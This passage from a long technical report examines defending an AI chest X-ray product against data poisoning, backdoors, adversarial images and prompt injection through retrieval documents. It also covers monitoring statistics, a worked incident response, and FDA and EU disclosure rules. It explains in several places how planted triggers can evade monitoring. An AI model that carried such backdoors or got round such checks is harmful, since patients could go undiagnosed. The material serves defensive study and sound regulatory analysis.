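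The simplest thing to monitor is how often the product flags an X-ray. Suppose it normally flags 4%, and a poisoned update makes it miss 12 collapsed lungs it would otherwise have flagged in every 10,000 X-rays, all on images from portable machines, which are used for patients too ill to move. A hospital that takes 4,500 X-rays a month expects 180 flags, with a standard deviation of 13 from chance, and the poisoning removes about five. The 20 hospitals together expect 3,600 flags a month, with a standard deviation of 59, and the poisoning removes 108. Someone might notice the combined drop after two or three months, but a season with slightly fewer collapsed lungs would look the same.

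Separate figures for each type of machine work much better. If a tenth of the X-rays come from portable machines, the 20 hospitals expect 360 flags a month on those images, with a standard deviation of 19, so a drop of 108 stands out in the first month. The manufacturer doesn't know in advance which group an attacker will affect, so it has to monitor many groups. With 50 independent groups and an alarm at two standard deviations in either direction, chance would cause about two false alarms a month. Setting the alarm at three standard deviations would reduce that to about one every seven months.

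Even a clear drop in performance on portable machines looks at first like a fault in the machines. Two comparisons help narrow down the cause. Running the installed version on the test images saved at release shows whether its answers have changed since then. Running the previous version on recent X-rays shows whether the installed version or the new images caused the drop.

| Cause | Installed version on saved test images | Previous version on recent X-rays | Further check |
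|---|---|---|---|
| Different patients | Same as at release | Similar drop | Age, ward and diagnosis of recent patients |
| New settings on the machines | Same | Similar drop | Service log; X-ray of a standard test object |
| Images altered on the way to the product | Same | Probably a similar drop | Signature added by the X-ray machine |
| Poisoned retraining | Same, since the release tests missed it | Flags the missed collapses | What the missed cases have in common |
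| Replaced model file | May differ | Flags the missed collapses | Hash of the installed file |
| Poisoning older than both versions | Same | Similar drop | Still older versions; another vendor's product |

These two comparisons alone cannot distinguish old poisoning from a change in patients or machines. If an attacker alters images a little more each month, the changes could also be mistaken for the effects of an ageing scanner, unless someone checks the images' signatures.

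Hospitals can't assume that anyone is monitoring in this way. Manufacturers should have a monitoring plan as part of their quality system, according to the draft, but the FDA generally doesn't require them to submit one for a device cleared through the 510(k) route, which relies on similarity to a device already on the market.

### A suspected poisoning, from first report to repair

Suppose that on 1 September 2026 radiologists at two hospitals report nine collapsed lungs that the product didn't flag, all on portable X-rays. The manufacturer runs all four released versions on the nine images. Versions 1 and 2 flag all nine, while versions 3 and 4 flag none. The images are therefore readable, and the fault first appeared in version 3, released in January 2026.

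Even without proof of an attack, the manufacturer should warn the hospitals that day that an unflagged portable X-ray may still show a collapsed lung, and ask radiologists to read those images first. It should also stop accepting new training data and preserve the logs, the suspicious images and both faulty versions as evidence.

Next, the manufacturer checks version 2 on the saved test images and on recent X-rays, then restores it. It should put the old weights into the current software, because reinstalling the whole package from July 2025 would bring back any security flaws fixed since then. The FDA notes that manufacturers can take some actions to correct performance without a new submission, so the manufacturer should check whether this is one of them.

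To find the bad data, the manufacturer compares the image lists for versions 2 and 3, which differ by, say, 10,000 images. The provenance records show that 250 of the portable X-rays labelled "normal" came from one account at one hospital, and a radiologist finds collapsed lungs in several of them. A similarity search such as SAGE can then use these few confirmed examples to look for more. The account holder may not be to blame, because someone may have stolen the password or a faulty export program may have mixed up the labels. The hospital has to investigate, but the manufacturer can remove the images before the investigation is finished.

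Finding the affected patients takes more work. Between January and the end of August, the 20 hospitals took about 729,000 X-rays, roughly 73,000 of them with portable machines. If every hospital installed version 3 on the day of release, versions 3 and 4 read them all. The manufacturer asks the hospitals to run version 2 on the portable images and has radiologists reread those that only version 2 flags. These should include about 875 missed collapses, at a rate of 12 per 10,000 of all X-rays. If version 2 alone also flags 1% of portable images for harmless reasons, that adds about 730. At two minutes each, rereading 1,600 images takes about 53 hours.

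Most of these patients probably received the right diagnosis, perhaps late, because a radiologist reads every image whether or not the product flags it. The urgent cases are those whose original report omits the collapse. Version 2 also misses some collapses, so radiologists should reread a random sample of the remaining portable images.

To repair the model, the manufacturer removes everything that came from the suspect account, not only the 250 images, and retrains from scratch or from version 2's weights. Continuing to train version 4 on clean data is risky because Souly and colleagues found that further clean training weakened a planted behaviour only slowly. The new version must flag the nine original cases and the others that radiologists confirmed.

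Under US regulations, a manufacturer generally has 30 calendar days to report a death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction that its device may have caused, and five working days if it has to act quickly to prevent substantial harm to the public. It has ten working days to report a correction or removal intended to reduce a risk to health, which would probably include withdrawing version 4. The 30 days start when the manufacturer learns of the event, so it can't wait until it knows whether the cause was an attack.

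### When there is no clean version to restore

Restoring an old version helps only if it was trained before the poisoning began. If the technician had started before version 1, all four versions would miss the nine collapses. Estimates by Abtahi and colleagues suggest how far back a manufacturer might have to go. With a release every six months, poisoning discovered after 12 months would have affected three versions, and poisoning that went unnoticed for three to five years, their estimate for organ allocation, seven to eleven. Model files are small compared with the images, so a manufacturer should keep every version it has released.

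If a manufacturer kept the old model but not the training data, it could still restore version 2, but it couldn't inspect the images added for version 3 or train a replacement on the clean ones. It would have to collect data again, and meanwhile hospitals would use an increasingly outdated version.

Duties to delete patient data can conflict with keeping training data for an investigation. Agreements with hospitals often require a company to return or destroy records when the contract ends. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions, including for some scientific research. Individual requests do little harm to an investigation. If 1% of patients withdraw at random, about two or three of 250 poisoned images are deleted. If a whole hospital leaves and its 16,700 images are deleted, every poisoned image may be among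 them.

Keeping only the hashes doesn't fully avoid the privacy problem, because anyone who has a patient's X-ray file could compute its hash and look for it in the list. This would be a form of membership inference that doesn't require access to the model. The manufacturer can reduce the risk with a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key.

A more practical arrangement is for each hospital to keep its own images, as it generally must for medical records, while the manufacturer keeps a list of the ones it used. The contract would give the manufacturer the right to re-examine those images if it suspects poisoning, for a fixed period such as two years after the last version trained on them. Deleting a patient's image doesn't remove its effect on the weights of a model already trained on it, so the version record should show which released versions were trained on images that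 have since been deleted. The manufacturer would then know when a rollback reinstalls one of those versions.

### Planned updates and the change control plan

Every retraining is another chance for poisoned data to enter the product. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer make changes agreed in advance with the FDA without a new submission. The FDA authorises the planned changes as part of a marketing application, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024). The agency accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, and its current recommendations are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

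According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their expected impact. For the collapsed-lung product, the plan could allow retraining every six months on images from named hospitals, with the same network design and purpose. It would not cover a new finding, such as broken ribs, or a version that patients use at home.

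The plan saves time, but it also means that no FDA reviewer examines version 3 before hospitals install it. If the plan requires only that overall accuracy must not fall, a poisoned version can meet that condition, because a backdoor barely changes accuracy on ordinary images. The manufacturer should therefore write security checks into the plan, with a limit for each that stops the release:

- **Data.** Every new image has a provenance record and a matching hash, and nobody has exceeded the limit on images per person.
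- **Search for poison.** The manufacturer has audited the new batch and run the statistical searches, and the same checks found a stated share of deliberately planted images.
- **Comparison.** A radiologist has looked at the images on which the old and new versions disagree, sorted by machine type and patient group.
- **Attacks in use.** Results against altered images and prompt injection are no worse than for the previous version.
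- **Software.** The product has passed fuzz testing, which feeds it malformed input, and penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break in. The FDA's draft names these two tests as the minimum.
- **Trial run.** The new version has run silently beside the old one at a few hospitals before it affects any patient.

In the poisoning example, a month's trial at two hospitals would cover 9,000 X-rays, including about 11 showing collapsed lungs that the software failed to flag. These would be easy to miss in the totals, but a radiologist reviewing perhaps 360 disagreements would probably notice 11 missed collapses, all from portable machines.

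### Models that the supplier changes

The manufacturer of the collapsed-lung detector decides when the detector changes, but a supplier that hosts the language model that writes the draft sentences can replace that model overnight while the product's version number stays the same.

The FDA raised this problem in a discussion paper released on 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance and sets no requirements. The agency took comments until 19 October 2026 and received hundreds, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Products like the invented one are approaching the market. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* names two that draft reports on chest X-rays, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. Both received the FDA's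 breakthrough designation in 2026, which speeds up development and review but doesn't authorise sale.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists three ways such a device can change: the manufacturer updates or retrains it, the model keeps evolving in use, or the supplier of the underlying model updates it. The FDA is considering responses ranging from an entry in the manufacturer's quality records to authorisation before the change takes effect. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the manufacturer has to evaluate the finished device, whoever makes the change.

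One proposal is to repeat the pre-authorisation tests after each change to the model, its instructions, its retrieval or its safeguards, and compare the results with the original baseline. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that change control plans fit generative AI devices less well, because manufacturers can't specify a supplier's future updates in advance. One group of the proposed tests covers prompt injection, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), so repeating these tests would also show whether an update had made the model easier to manipulate.

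Manufacturers can repeat tests after a change only if they know it happened. Lenz (2026) observes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that under the FDA's quality rules a design change triggers new verification after release, but these products can drift without any distinct change. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells this kind of work, has proposed rerunning a fixed test every night. Suppose the manufacturer has the model draft sentences for 200 saved cases each night, and the model normally omits a finding in 1% of them. An alarm set at six omissions would go off by chance on fewer than one night in 50. If an update raised the omission rate to 3%, the alarm would go off on the first night a little over half the time, and a few more nights would probably be enough to detect the increase. The test wouldn't detect a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the 200 cases.

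That limitation also matters for the paper's most debated idea, which is to accept more uncertainty before authorisation in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports it because a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring continues. Lenz doubts that the FDA will go far in this direction, since in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such trade-offs. The argument for monitoring is good for ordinary errors but weaker for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can design a fault that stays hidden until a trigger appears, and monitoring may not detect it before it harms a patient.

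The supply contract should require the supplier to keep the exact model version unchanged for a stated period, give notice before any change, and keep the old version available long enough for the manufacturer to test the new one. If the supplier switches off the old version, the manufacturer cannot roll back. The collapsed-lung product needs a fallback for that case, such as turning off the drafted sentence while the detector continues to flag X-rays.

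The FDA also asks whether model suppliers should be able to submit a voluntary master file, which is confidential but which device manufacturers can refer to in their own submissions with the supplier's permission. Hall Render lists possible contents, including the origin of the training data, known failures and commitments about updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Innolitics quotes the FDA's concern that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose". Even if a supplier submitted a complete file, the FDA's reviewers would see it, but the manufacturer and the hospital might still learn nothing about possible poisoning.

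### Bills of materials for models and data

An AI bill of materials extends the software bill of materials, which US law already requires for many connected devices, to the models and datasets in a product. For the collapsed-lung product, it might look like this:

| Component | What to list | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Version, hash, starting network | Manufacturer |
| Starting network | Developer, version, hash, image collections used for training | Its developer, who may have published some of it |
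| Training and test images | Hospitals, dates, numbers, identifier of the list | Manufacturer |
| Program that extracts labels from reports | Version, measured error rate | Manufacturer |
| Language model | Supplier, exact version, training text | Supplier, who may not disclose the text |
| Model that searches the retrieval store | Supplier, version | Manufacturer or supplier |
| Guidelines in the store | Document, editor, date | Each hospital |

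A list of the datasets and models used to build each product version is most useful when someone outside the company discovers a problem. If researchers announced that a public X-ray collection contained planted images, a manufacturer with such lists could identify every affected product and version in minutes. Without them, it would have to rely on the memory of engineers who may have left the company. The list has to record which earlier model each model was trained from, as well as the hashes. Further training changes a model's weights, so its hash no longer matches the original's, even though a planted behaviour may survive.

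Bills of materials for models and data are less developed than those for software. Public databases assign standard numbers to known software flaws, so a program can automatically check a device's components against them. Nothing as well established exists for poisoned models or datasets, so a manufacturer has to follow the research and notices from its suppliers. A bill of materials also doesn't show that any component is free of poisoning. An entry that lists the training text as "undisclosed" is still useful, because it shows the hospital which part of the product nobody outside the supplier can check.

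## What regulators and hospital buyers ask manufacturers to disclose

In the United States, the manufacturer of the collapsed-lung product gives information about the product's security to the FDA, hospitals and the public. The FDA receives the premarket submission, the file a manufacturer sends to get a device authorised, and keeps most of it confidential. Hospitals receive the manual and other labelling, and can send the manufacturer questions. The public can read only a short summary. The FDA asks for much more information about attacks on the model than hospitals or patients see, but most of these requests are recommendations rather than requirements.

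The table sorts the main American and European demands. The last column shows whether each one mentions poisoning, altered inputs, model theft or leakage of training data.

| Who receives the information | Demand | Does it bind? | Does it name attacks on the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Section 524B of the US device law | Yes | No |
| Regulator | FDA cybersecurity guidance, February 2026 | No | It covers AI devices in general terms |
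| Regulator | FDA draft guidance on AI devices, January 2025 | No | Yes, seven risks |
| Hospital | US ban on false or misleading labelling | Yes | No |
| Hospital | Labelling items in the February 2026 guidance | No | No |
| Hospital | EU medical device regulation | Yes | No |
| Hospital | EU AI Act | Yes, from the date in the amended Act | Yes |
| Hospital | MDS2, a standard security form | Only if a contract requires it | Not in the 2019 edition |
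| Public | FDA summary of the submission | Yes for most devices, but the FDA only recommends most of the AI content | No |

### What US law requires

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to "cyber devices". The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) gives the definition. A cyber device includes software that the manufacturer validated, installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and has characteristics that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The collapsed-lung product qualifies, since hospitals download its models from an update server. Since 29 March 2023, the submission for a cyber device has had to contain:

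- a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after release, including a procedure for handling flaws that outsiders report;
- information showing that the manufacturer's processes give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure;
- a software bill of materials.

A manufacturer that fails to maintain the secure processes commits a prohibited act under the same law.

The law has two gaps for AI products. First, it applies when a manufacturer makes a submission, so a device authorised in 2021 and not significantly changed since may never have had to meet it. Updates made under a predetermined change control plan don't need a new submission either. A hospital should therefore ask for the dates of a product's first and latest authorisations. Second, none of the requirements mentions models or training data. A manufacturer could submit a complete software bill of materials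 for a detector with poisoned weights, because the list covers software components.

Labelling rules matter more for claims about resilience. Under US law, a device is "misbranded" if its labelling is false or misleading in any respect. The FDA adds that inadequate cybersecurity information in the labelling may misbrand a device, for example because users then lack adequate directions for use. If the manual for the collapsed-lung detector claimed that it "resists adversarial attacks" when the manufacturer had tested it only with random noise, the claim would probably be misleading, because such tests give almost no evidence of how the detector handles deliberate alterations. US law doesn't require the manufacturer to publish an attack success rate, but it limits the claims the manufacturer can make without measuring one.

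### The cybersecurity guidance of February 2026

The FDA issued its current cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026, replacing the June 2025 version. According to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), the agency used a procedure meant for minor policy changes and technical clarifications. The revision aligns the guidance with quality rules that took effect the day before and incorporate the international standard ISO 13485. A manufacturer that prepared its file under the June 2025 version should therefore find the recommendations little changed.

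In FDA guidance, "should" indicates a recommendation. A manufacturer may take another approach if it satisfies the law, though it has to convince the reviewer that its approach works.

The FDA judges a device partly by five security objectives, and applies them to devices that contain AI:

- authenticity, including integrity;
- authorisation;
- availability;
- confidentiality;
- secure and timely updates.

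Data poisoning shows that these objectives fit a trained model awkwardly. When a technician puts altered X-rays into a routine export, the sender is authorised, the connection is authentic and the product stays available. The manufacturer can claim to meet all five objectives for its network and software even if a detector trained on those X-rays misses collapsed lungs. To address poisoning, it has to apply "integrity" to the training images and labels as well, a reading that is consistent with the term but not explicit in it.

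Some of the documents the FDA recommends suit AI products better. One is a "multi-patient harm view", in which the manufacturer explains how the system would defend against or respond to an attack that could harm many patients at once. The FDA's example is a set of bedside monitors that all restart together. A poisoned version of the collapsed-lung detector, installed at 20 hospitals, could also harm many patients at once, but nobody would see it happen.

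The guidance also lists what a penetration testing report should contain: the testers' independence and expertise, the scope, duration and methods of the testing, and the findings. If an outside firm did the testing, the FDA wants the firm's original report. Scope matters most for an AI product, because even thorough testing of the login page and update server may not show how the product handles altered X-rays.

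The FDA recommends that manufacturers who defer fixing flaws have a plan that lists the flaws, the expected release date of the fix, whether devices sold in the meantime will get it, and how long it will take to reach them. A flaw in a code library fits this format well, but weakness against altered images doesn't, because retraining may reduce it without removing it, and the manufacturer may have no date to give. It would be more honest to list such a weakness as permanent and say which safeguard, such as a radiologist who reads every image, makes it acceptable.

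Documentation should increase with cybersecurity risk, which the FDA treats separately from the risk of ordinary software errors. In the FDA's example, a thermometer with no connections needs little documentation, while one that controls a treatment or is connected to a network needs much more. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer that retrains a detector on customers' images should provide more documentation, even if the detector's purpose never changes.

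### What hospitals should find in the labelling

The FDA gives 14 examples of security information for users, including a list of network ports, diagrams, instructions for secure installation and updates, a description of what the device does when it detects an attack, the log files it keeps, backup and restore procedures, when support ends, and how to wipe data from the device before disposal. Section 524B requires manufacturers to submit a software bill of materials to the agency, but the FDA only recommends giving users a machine-readable copy and keeping it current.

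None of the 14 items concerns training data, tests with altered inputs, or query limits, though several could easily cover them. For example, the item on backup covers how a hospital can restore an authenticated configuration, and the collapsed-lung manufacturer could add how to return to an earlier model version. Under the item on logs, it could state that each result carries a version number. But a manufacturer can follow the whole list literally and still leave the hospital unable to tell which model version analyzed each X-ray.

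When manufacturers pass security tasks on to users, the FDA sensibly wants them to describe the tasks in detail and consider including them in usability testing, to make sure that those types of users can carry them out. The collapsed-lung product relies on hospital staff to approve changes to the guidelines in its retrieval store. Under the FDA's approach, the manufacturer would give some of those staff a guideline containing hidden instructions and see whether they catch it. If most of them don't, the manufacturer has passed on a task that the hospital can't perform.

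Different people in a hospital need different parts of this information, and few would find their part in one long security document. In an appendix to its draft on AI devices, the FDA lists purchasers, administrators, clinicians, patients and maintenance technicians as possible users, and asks manufacturers to work out what each needs to know and when. For the collapsed-lung product, the purchaser needs the attack-test results before signing. The network administrator needs the port list at installation, and the person who edits the guidelines needs to know that the language model may follow instructions contained in a document. A radiologist needs a warning at the moment of use, for instance that the manufacturer has withdrawn the installed version.

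According to the same appendix, telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. Disclosing that the detector fails on 60% of altered X-rays does not make it safe to use the detector to clear scans as normal without a human reading them.

### The seven risks in the draft on AI devices

The FDA's only detailed list of attacks on AI models is in its January 2025 draft guidance. Under the draft, manufacturers should follow the general cybersecurity guidance and add AI-specific details to the threat model, risk assessment, labelling and other documents. The draft still refers to the 2023 edition of the cybersecurity guidance, which the FDA has since replaced twice.

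The table lists the seven risks the FDA gives as examples and the controls it suggests. The last column gives what the draft's two minimum tests, fuzz testing and penetration testing, could find, inferred from how they work.

| Risk | How the FDA describes it | Suggested controls | What the two minimum tests could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone injects fake or maliciously altered data | Validate, authenticate and clean data; look for anomalies; use hashes; adversarial training | Whether an outsider can reach the training data; not images that an employee altered |
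| Model inversion or stealing | Someone uses forged or altered data to infer details of a model or replicate it | Watermarks | Whether an intruder can take the file; not copying by ordinary queries |
| Model evasion | Someone crafts or modifies inputs to cause wrong classifications | Adversarial training; strict input checks | Little, since an altered X-ray is a valid file |
| Data leakage | Someone exploits a vulnerability to get at training or patient data | Access controls; encryption; removal of identifiers | Access to stored records; not membership inference |
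| Overfitting | Someone deliberately overfits a model, so that it copes badly with modified patient data | Differential privacy; secure multi-party computation; data authentication | Nothing |
| Model bias | Someone manipulates training data, plants a backdoor or exploits an existing bias | The same as for overfitting | Nothing |
| Performance drift | Someone gradually shifts the input data | Continuous monitoring | Nothing, since drift develops in use |

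A fuzz tester might submit an X-ray with a negative width or half its pixels missing to see whether the product crashes. Adversarial examples and images carrying backdoor triggers are well formed, so the product processes them without a software error. A manufacturer could run both minimum tests properly and learn nothing about three of the seven risks and little about model evasion.

The draft closes part of this gap by asking the manufacturer to explain how its testing suits the model's risks. A manufacturer that submitted only the two tests would have to explain why they are enough, which it couldn't do for a detector that retrains on hospital images. Outsiders can't easily tell how firmly reviewers press this point, because the answers are in confidential files.

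### Controls that don't match the risk

Adversarial training works less well against poisoning than the draft implies, because it is a defence against altered inputs. If a collapsed lung is labelled "normal" in the training data, adversarial training teaches the detector to give that wrong answer more reliably. The other suggested controls for poisoning (authentication, cleaning, anomaly detection and hashes) are sound, within the limits described earlier.

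The FDA lists differential privacy, secure multi-party computation and watermarks as defences against forged data that introduces overfitting or bias. Differential privacy weakens the effect of small amounts of poisoned data, but its formal guarantee offers almost no protection against poisoned records from 250 patients. Secure multi-party computation lets several hospitals train a model together without revealing their records, but, like federated learning, it makes poisoning harder to investigate. A watermark helps an owner prove theft and has no effect on forged data.

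The seven risks don't include prompt injection or false documents in a retrieval store. Both could count as evasion, because the attacker modifies an input, but the suggested control, checking that data "conforms to expected patterns", is weak against a plausible sentence in a guideline. The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI raises such questions but isn't guidance. A manufacturer that organises its file strictly around the seven risks would leave out the easiest attack on the product's language model.

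### Explaining trade-offs

The FDA asks manufacturers that use differential privacy or adversarial training as controls to explain how they dealt with the resulting losses, such as lower accuracy.

This is one of the draft's most useful requests. The collapsed-lung manufacturer could answer it with the invented figures from the earlier table, where the detector at ε = 3 finds 70% of small collapses in women over 70 instead of 81%. If the manufacturer said only "we applied differential privacy," a reviewer could take it as a pure improvement. With the figures, the reviewer can ask whether protecting membership in a chest X-ray dataset is worth missing eleven more of every hundred such collapses.

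The draft doesn't ask for such an explanation when a manufacturer decides against a control. A company that skipped adversarial training because it reduced accuracy too much gave up some resilience, often for good reasons, and the hospital bears the remaining risk. It would make sense to document decisions to adopt a control and decisions to omit one in the same way.

### What reaches the public

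For most authorised devices, the FDA has to publish a summary of the submission. The FDA recommends that the summary for an AI device include:

- a statement that the device uses AI;
- how the AI serves the device's purpose;
- the type of model and its limitations;
- the size, source and patient characteristics of the development and test data, and how the manufacturer kept them separate;
- how confident the model's predictions are;
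- how the manufacturer will update and maintain the model.

None of these is about security. The manufacturer may also leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and many companies would classify attack results that way.

The draft also includes an example model card, a short standard summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. The card mentions security only briefly. Under "Risk Management", it has an entry for potential risks, with cybersecurity listed as one example alongside side effects, privacy and bias. A later entry covers "proactive approaches to address vulnerabilities". The FDA doesn't require a model card or any particular format.

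The draft's completed example shows how a manufacturer might fill in these fields for invented software that screens heart tracings for a "Disease X". It covers accuracy in detail, giving sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals and breaking results down by race, age, hospital and recording machine. It also explains in plain language that among 1,000 patients, the software would correctly identify 168 with the disease and wrongly flag 136 without it.

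The example's one sentence on security, which appears in both the summary and the model card, is that the manufacturer conducted cybersecurity testing and provided the documentation that the FDA recommends. It omits which tests were done, who did them and what they found. The risk field lists wrong results caused by bias, unsupported patients or unsupported hardware, but not by an attack. The vulnerabilities field contains a request that hospitals report any issue within 48 hours, which is a complaints procedure.

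Most manufacturers will probably copy this example, because matching the FDA's own wording is the safest choice in a submission. Revising it would be the easiest way for the FDA to improve public disclosure. Adding two lines that name the attacks tested and the results would help more than a new guidance document.

Other parts of the example are worth copying. Before a hospital uses the software on all its patients, it runs for a month while the manufacturer collects data and measures performance on some of them. All hospitals can see anonymised reports of the software's successes and failures at other sites. For the collapsed-lung product, 18 hospitals could learn from such a report that the software had missed collapses at the other two. However, the example's automatic performance check runs only every six months. The collapsed-lung manufacturer replaces its detector that often, so it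 could replace a poisoned version with one trained on the same images before the first check.

Manufacturers have a commercial reason to disclose more. The FDA reports that giving users appropriate information has more than doubled their willingness to use a device. The draft doesn't address whether this holds for unflattering security results.

### Whether the draft has become final

The FDA had not finalised the draft by early October 2026, and in July its web page still labelled the document "Not for implementation". The FDA had put finalising the draft on the B-list of its priorities for fiscal year 2026, which covers documents that it publishes if resources permit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA moved it to the top priorities for the next 12 months in its list for fiscal year 2027, published on 1 October 2026. The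 2027 list also includes a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

The text may change before then. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, reports that the two main device industry associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, asked for revisions. They object that the draft concentrates on complex AI devices and applies one approach to all of them. Their objection is reasonable for security too, because a small classifier that the manufacturer trained once, on data from known hospitals, faces fewer of the seven risks than a detector that retrains twice a year. But the cybersecurity guidance already lets manufacturers document less for lower-risk devices, and a simple model needs only a short explanation of why a risk doesn't apply.

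Until the FDA finalizes its draft, manufacturers can use it as the best available account of what reviewers may ask. They should not write that a product "complies with" it, because a draft sets no requirements.

In 2026 the FDA also recognised AAMI CR515, a consensus report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, which writes device standards. Recognition means that manufacturers can refer to the document in their submissions, but it doesn't make the document compulsory. The FDA recommends that a manufacturer declaring conformity with a recognised standard include supporting documentation. Hospitals should ask for the same documentation, because a declaration of conformity names a method but doesn't include the results.

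### The European Union

The EU's 2017 medical device regulation binds manufacturers directly and requires them to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security. In the instructions for use, they must also set out the hardware, network characteristics and IT security measures, including protection against unauthorised access, that a hospital needs to run the software as intended.

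This duty is stronger than the American recommendation on labelling, but it mostly concerns what the hospital has to provide. A manufacturer can meet it with firewall settings and password rules. The regulation also requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance for implants and for devices in the highest risk class. The summary must cover clinical evidence, remaining risks and warnings, but it need not cover security tests. The collapsed-lung product would probably fall in a lower class and not need a summary.

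The AI Act of 2024 goes much further. As adopted, Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks on training data, pre-trained components and confidentiality, as well as inputs designed to cause mistakes. Most of the attacks in this report are on that list. High-risk systems include AI devices that need an outside assessment under the device regulation, as the collapsed-lung product would.

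Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested the system for and that users can expect. The instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. Hospitals receive these instructions, so the Act legally entitles them to information that they have to request in the United States.

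The weak point is the word "level", because the article doesn't define a unit for cybersecurity. A hospital can compare 94% accuracy with 91%, but a manufacturer could report its cybersecurity as an attack success rate against a stated attack, or name a security certificate and consider the duty met. A hospital would learn very little from the certificate about poisoning or altered X-rays. Much will depend on the technical standards written to support the Act and on how strictly the assessing bodies read the article.

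The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 and changed the timetable for high-risk systems. Guides written before then typically give August 2027 as the date for AI in medical devices, but that date is no longer reliable. Manufacturers should take both the date and the rules for medical devices from the amended text. They have good reason to prepare early, because many of the required results come from tests they can run only during development, and they cannot reconstruct provenance records for images that arrived without them.

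### The forms that buyers use

Hospitals can also use a purchase contract to require any disclosure this section describes as voluntary. The manufacturer is then accountable to the hospital if it fails to provide the information.

The most common form is the Manufacturer Disclosure Statement for Medical Device Security, or MDS2. The manufacturer completes one for each product and gives it to every buyer. The FDA mentions it, along with the customer security documents described in an industry plan for device security, as a way to meet several of its labelling recommendations. The 2019 edition covers topics such as automatic logoff, audit logs, malware protection, encryption, remote service and the software bill of materials, mostly through yes-or-no questions. It has no section on AI, so the collapsed-lung manufacturer could answer every question favourably without saying where its training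 images came from.

MDS2 is still worth having, because an attacker could use a stolen password or an unprotected update server to replace or copy a model file. But its format is limited. A hospital that wants to know about poisoning has to add its own questions, and yes-or-no answers won't help much, because any company that computes hashes will say yes to "Do you protect against data poisoning?"

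The Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, publishes a model card for AI products in health care. The card covers a product's purpose, known risks, development data, maintenance and performance, and has room for security practices or accreditations. An accreditation usually concerns how a company protects its own systems and data, so it is useful for judging who could steal the model's weights but is weak evidence of how the model behaves under attack.

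In 2025 the Health Sector Coordinating Council promised guidance on purchased AI and an AI bill of materials, and it published guides in April and June 2026. It is an industry body, so its guides bind a manufacturer only if a contract refers to them.

A US health department rule from January 2024 requires developers of certified health-record software to show users facts about the predictive tools they supply, such as intended use, input data and validation. Developers must also analyse risks, including security risks, and publish a summary of how they manage them. The rule covers only tools that the record developer supplies, so it would not cover the collapsed-lung product, which is sold separately. In December 2025 the department proposed removing the transparency requirements, so a hospital should check whether they are still in force before relying on them.

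Small hospitals have the least bargaining power. A large hospital group can refuse to buy until it sees a penetration test report, while a single hospital taking 150 X-rays a day may get only the standard form. A manufacturer that prepares AI security answers for its most demanding customer could give them to every hospital at almost no extra cost. Hospitals could speed this up by asking the same questions.

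### What authorised products actually publish

Mitra and colleagues' review of public summaries, described earlier, found that most summaries for AI devices described no adequate security assessment. This finding can overstate how many manufacturers did nothing about security.

A study that only checked whether a summary mentions security could also make the opposite error, by treating the sentence in the FDA's Disease X example as full disclosure although it contains no result. Anyone who repeats the count should record separately whether the summary names an attack on the model, whether it gives a number, and whether it says who did the test, none of which the FDA's example does.

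If the FDA finalises its six summary items unchanged, the proportion of products with useful public security information will probably stay low, because none of the items requires it. Under an older US rule, some manufacturers cleared through the 510(k) route file a statement instead of a summary. In it, they promise to send anyone who asks, within 30 days, the safety and effectiveness information in their submission, excluding trade secrets. A hospital considering such a product can request this information in writing. If the manufacturer withholds its attack tests as confidential, the hospital can make their disclosure a condition of purchase.

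## Writing a resilience statement and checking one

A resilience statement lists the attacks a manufacturer tested its product against, the results, and how the manufacturer would recover from an attack. Hospitals use it to decide how to run the product safely. Its claims should be specific enough to test. US law sets no format, so the table below is only one way to write it.

The example statement covers version 5 of the collapsed-lung product, which the manufacturer trained after withdrawing versions 3 and 4. Because the manufacturer used differential privacy, version 5 detects 91% of collapses on ordinary X-rays, compared with 94% in the earlier example. All the figures are invented.

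| Item | Empty claim | Checkable claim (invented figures) | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks considered and excluded | "We assessed all relevant AI threats." | "We listed eight threats and tested seven. We did not test tampering at the language model's supplier, because the supplier does not allow it. We assume that a hospital's administrator can copy the weights." | Public |
| Data sources and checks | "We train on carefully curated data." | "We used 200,000 X-rays of 60,000 patients from 12 hospitals, at most 17,000 from any one. 96% have a complete provenance record. Radiologists reread 2,400 random images and found 31 wrong labels." | Public; the FDA also gets the hospitals' names |
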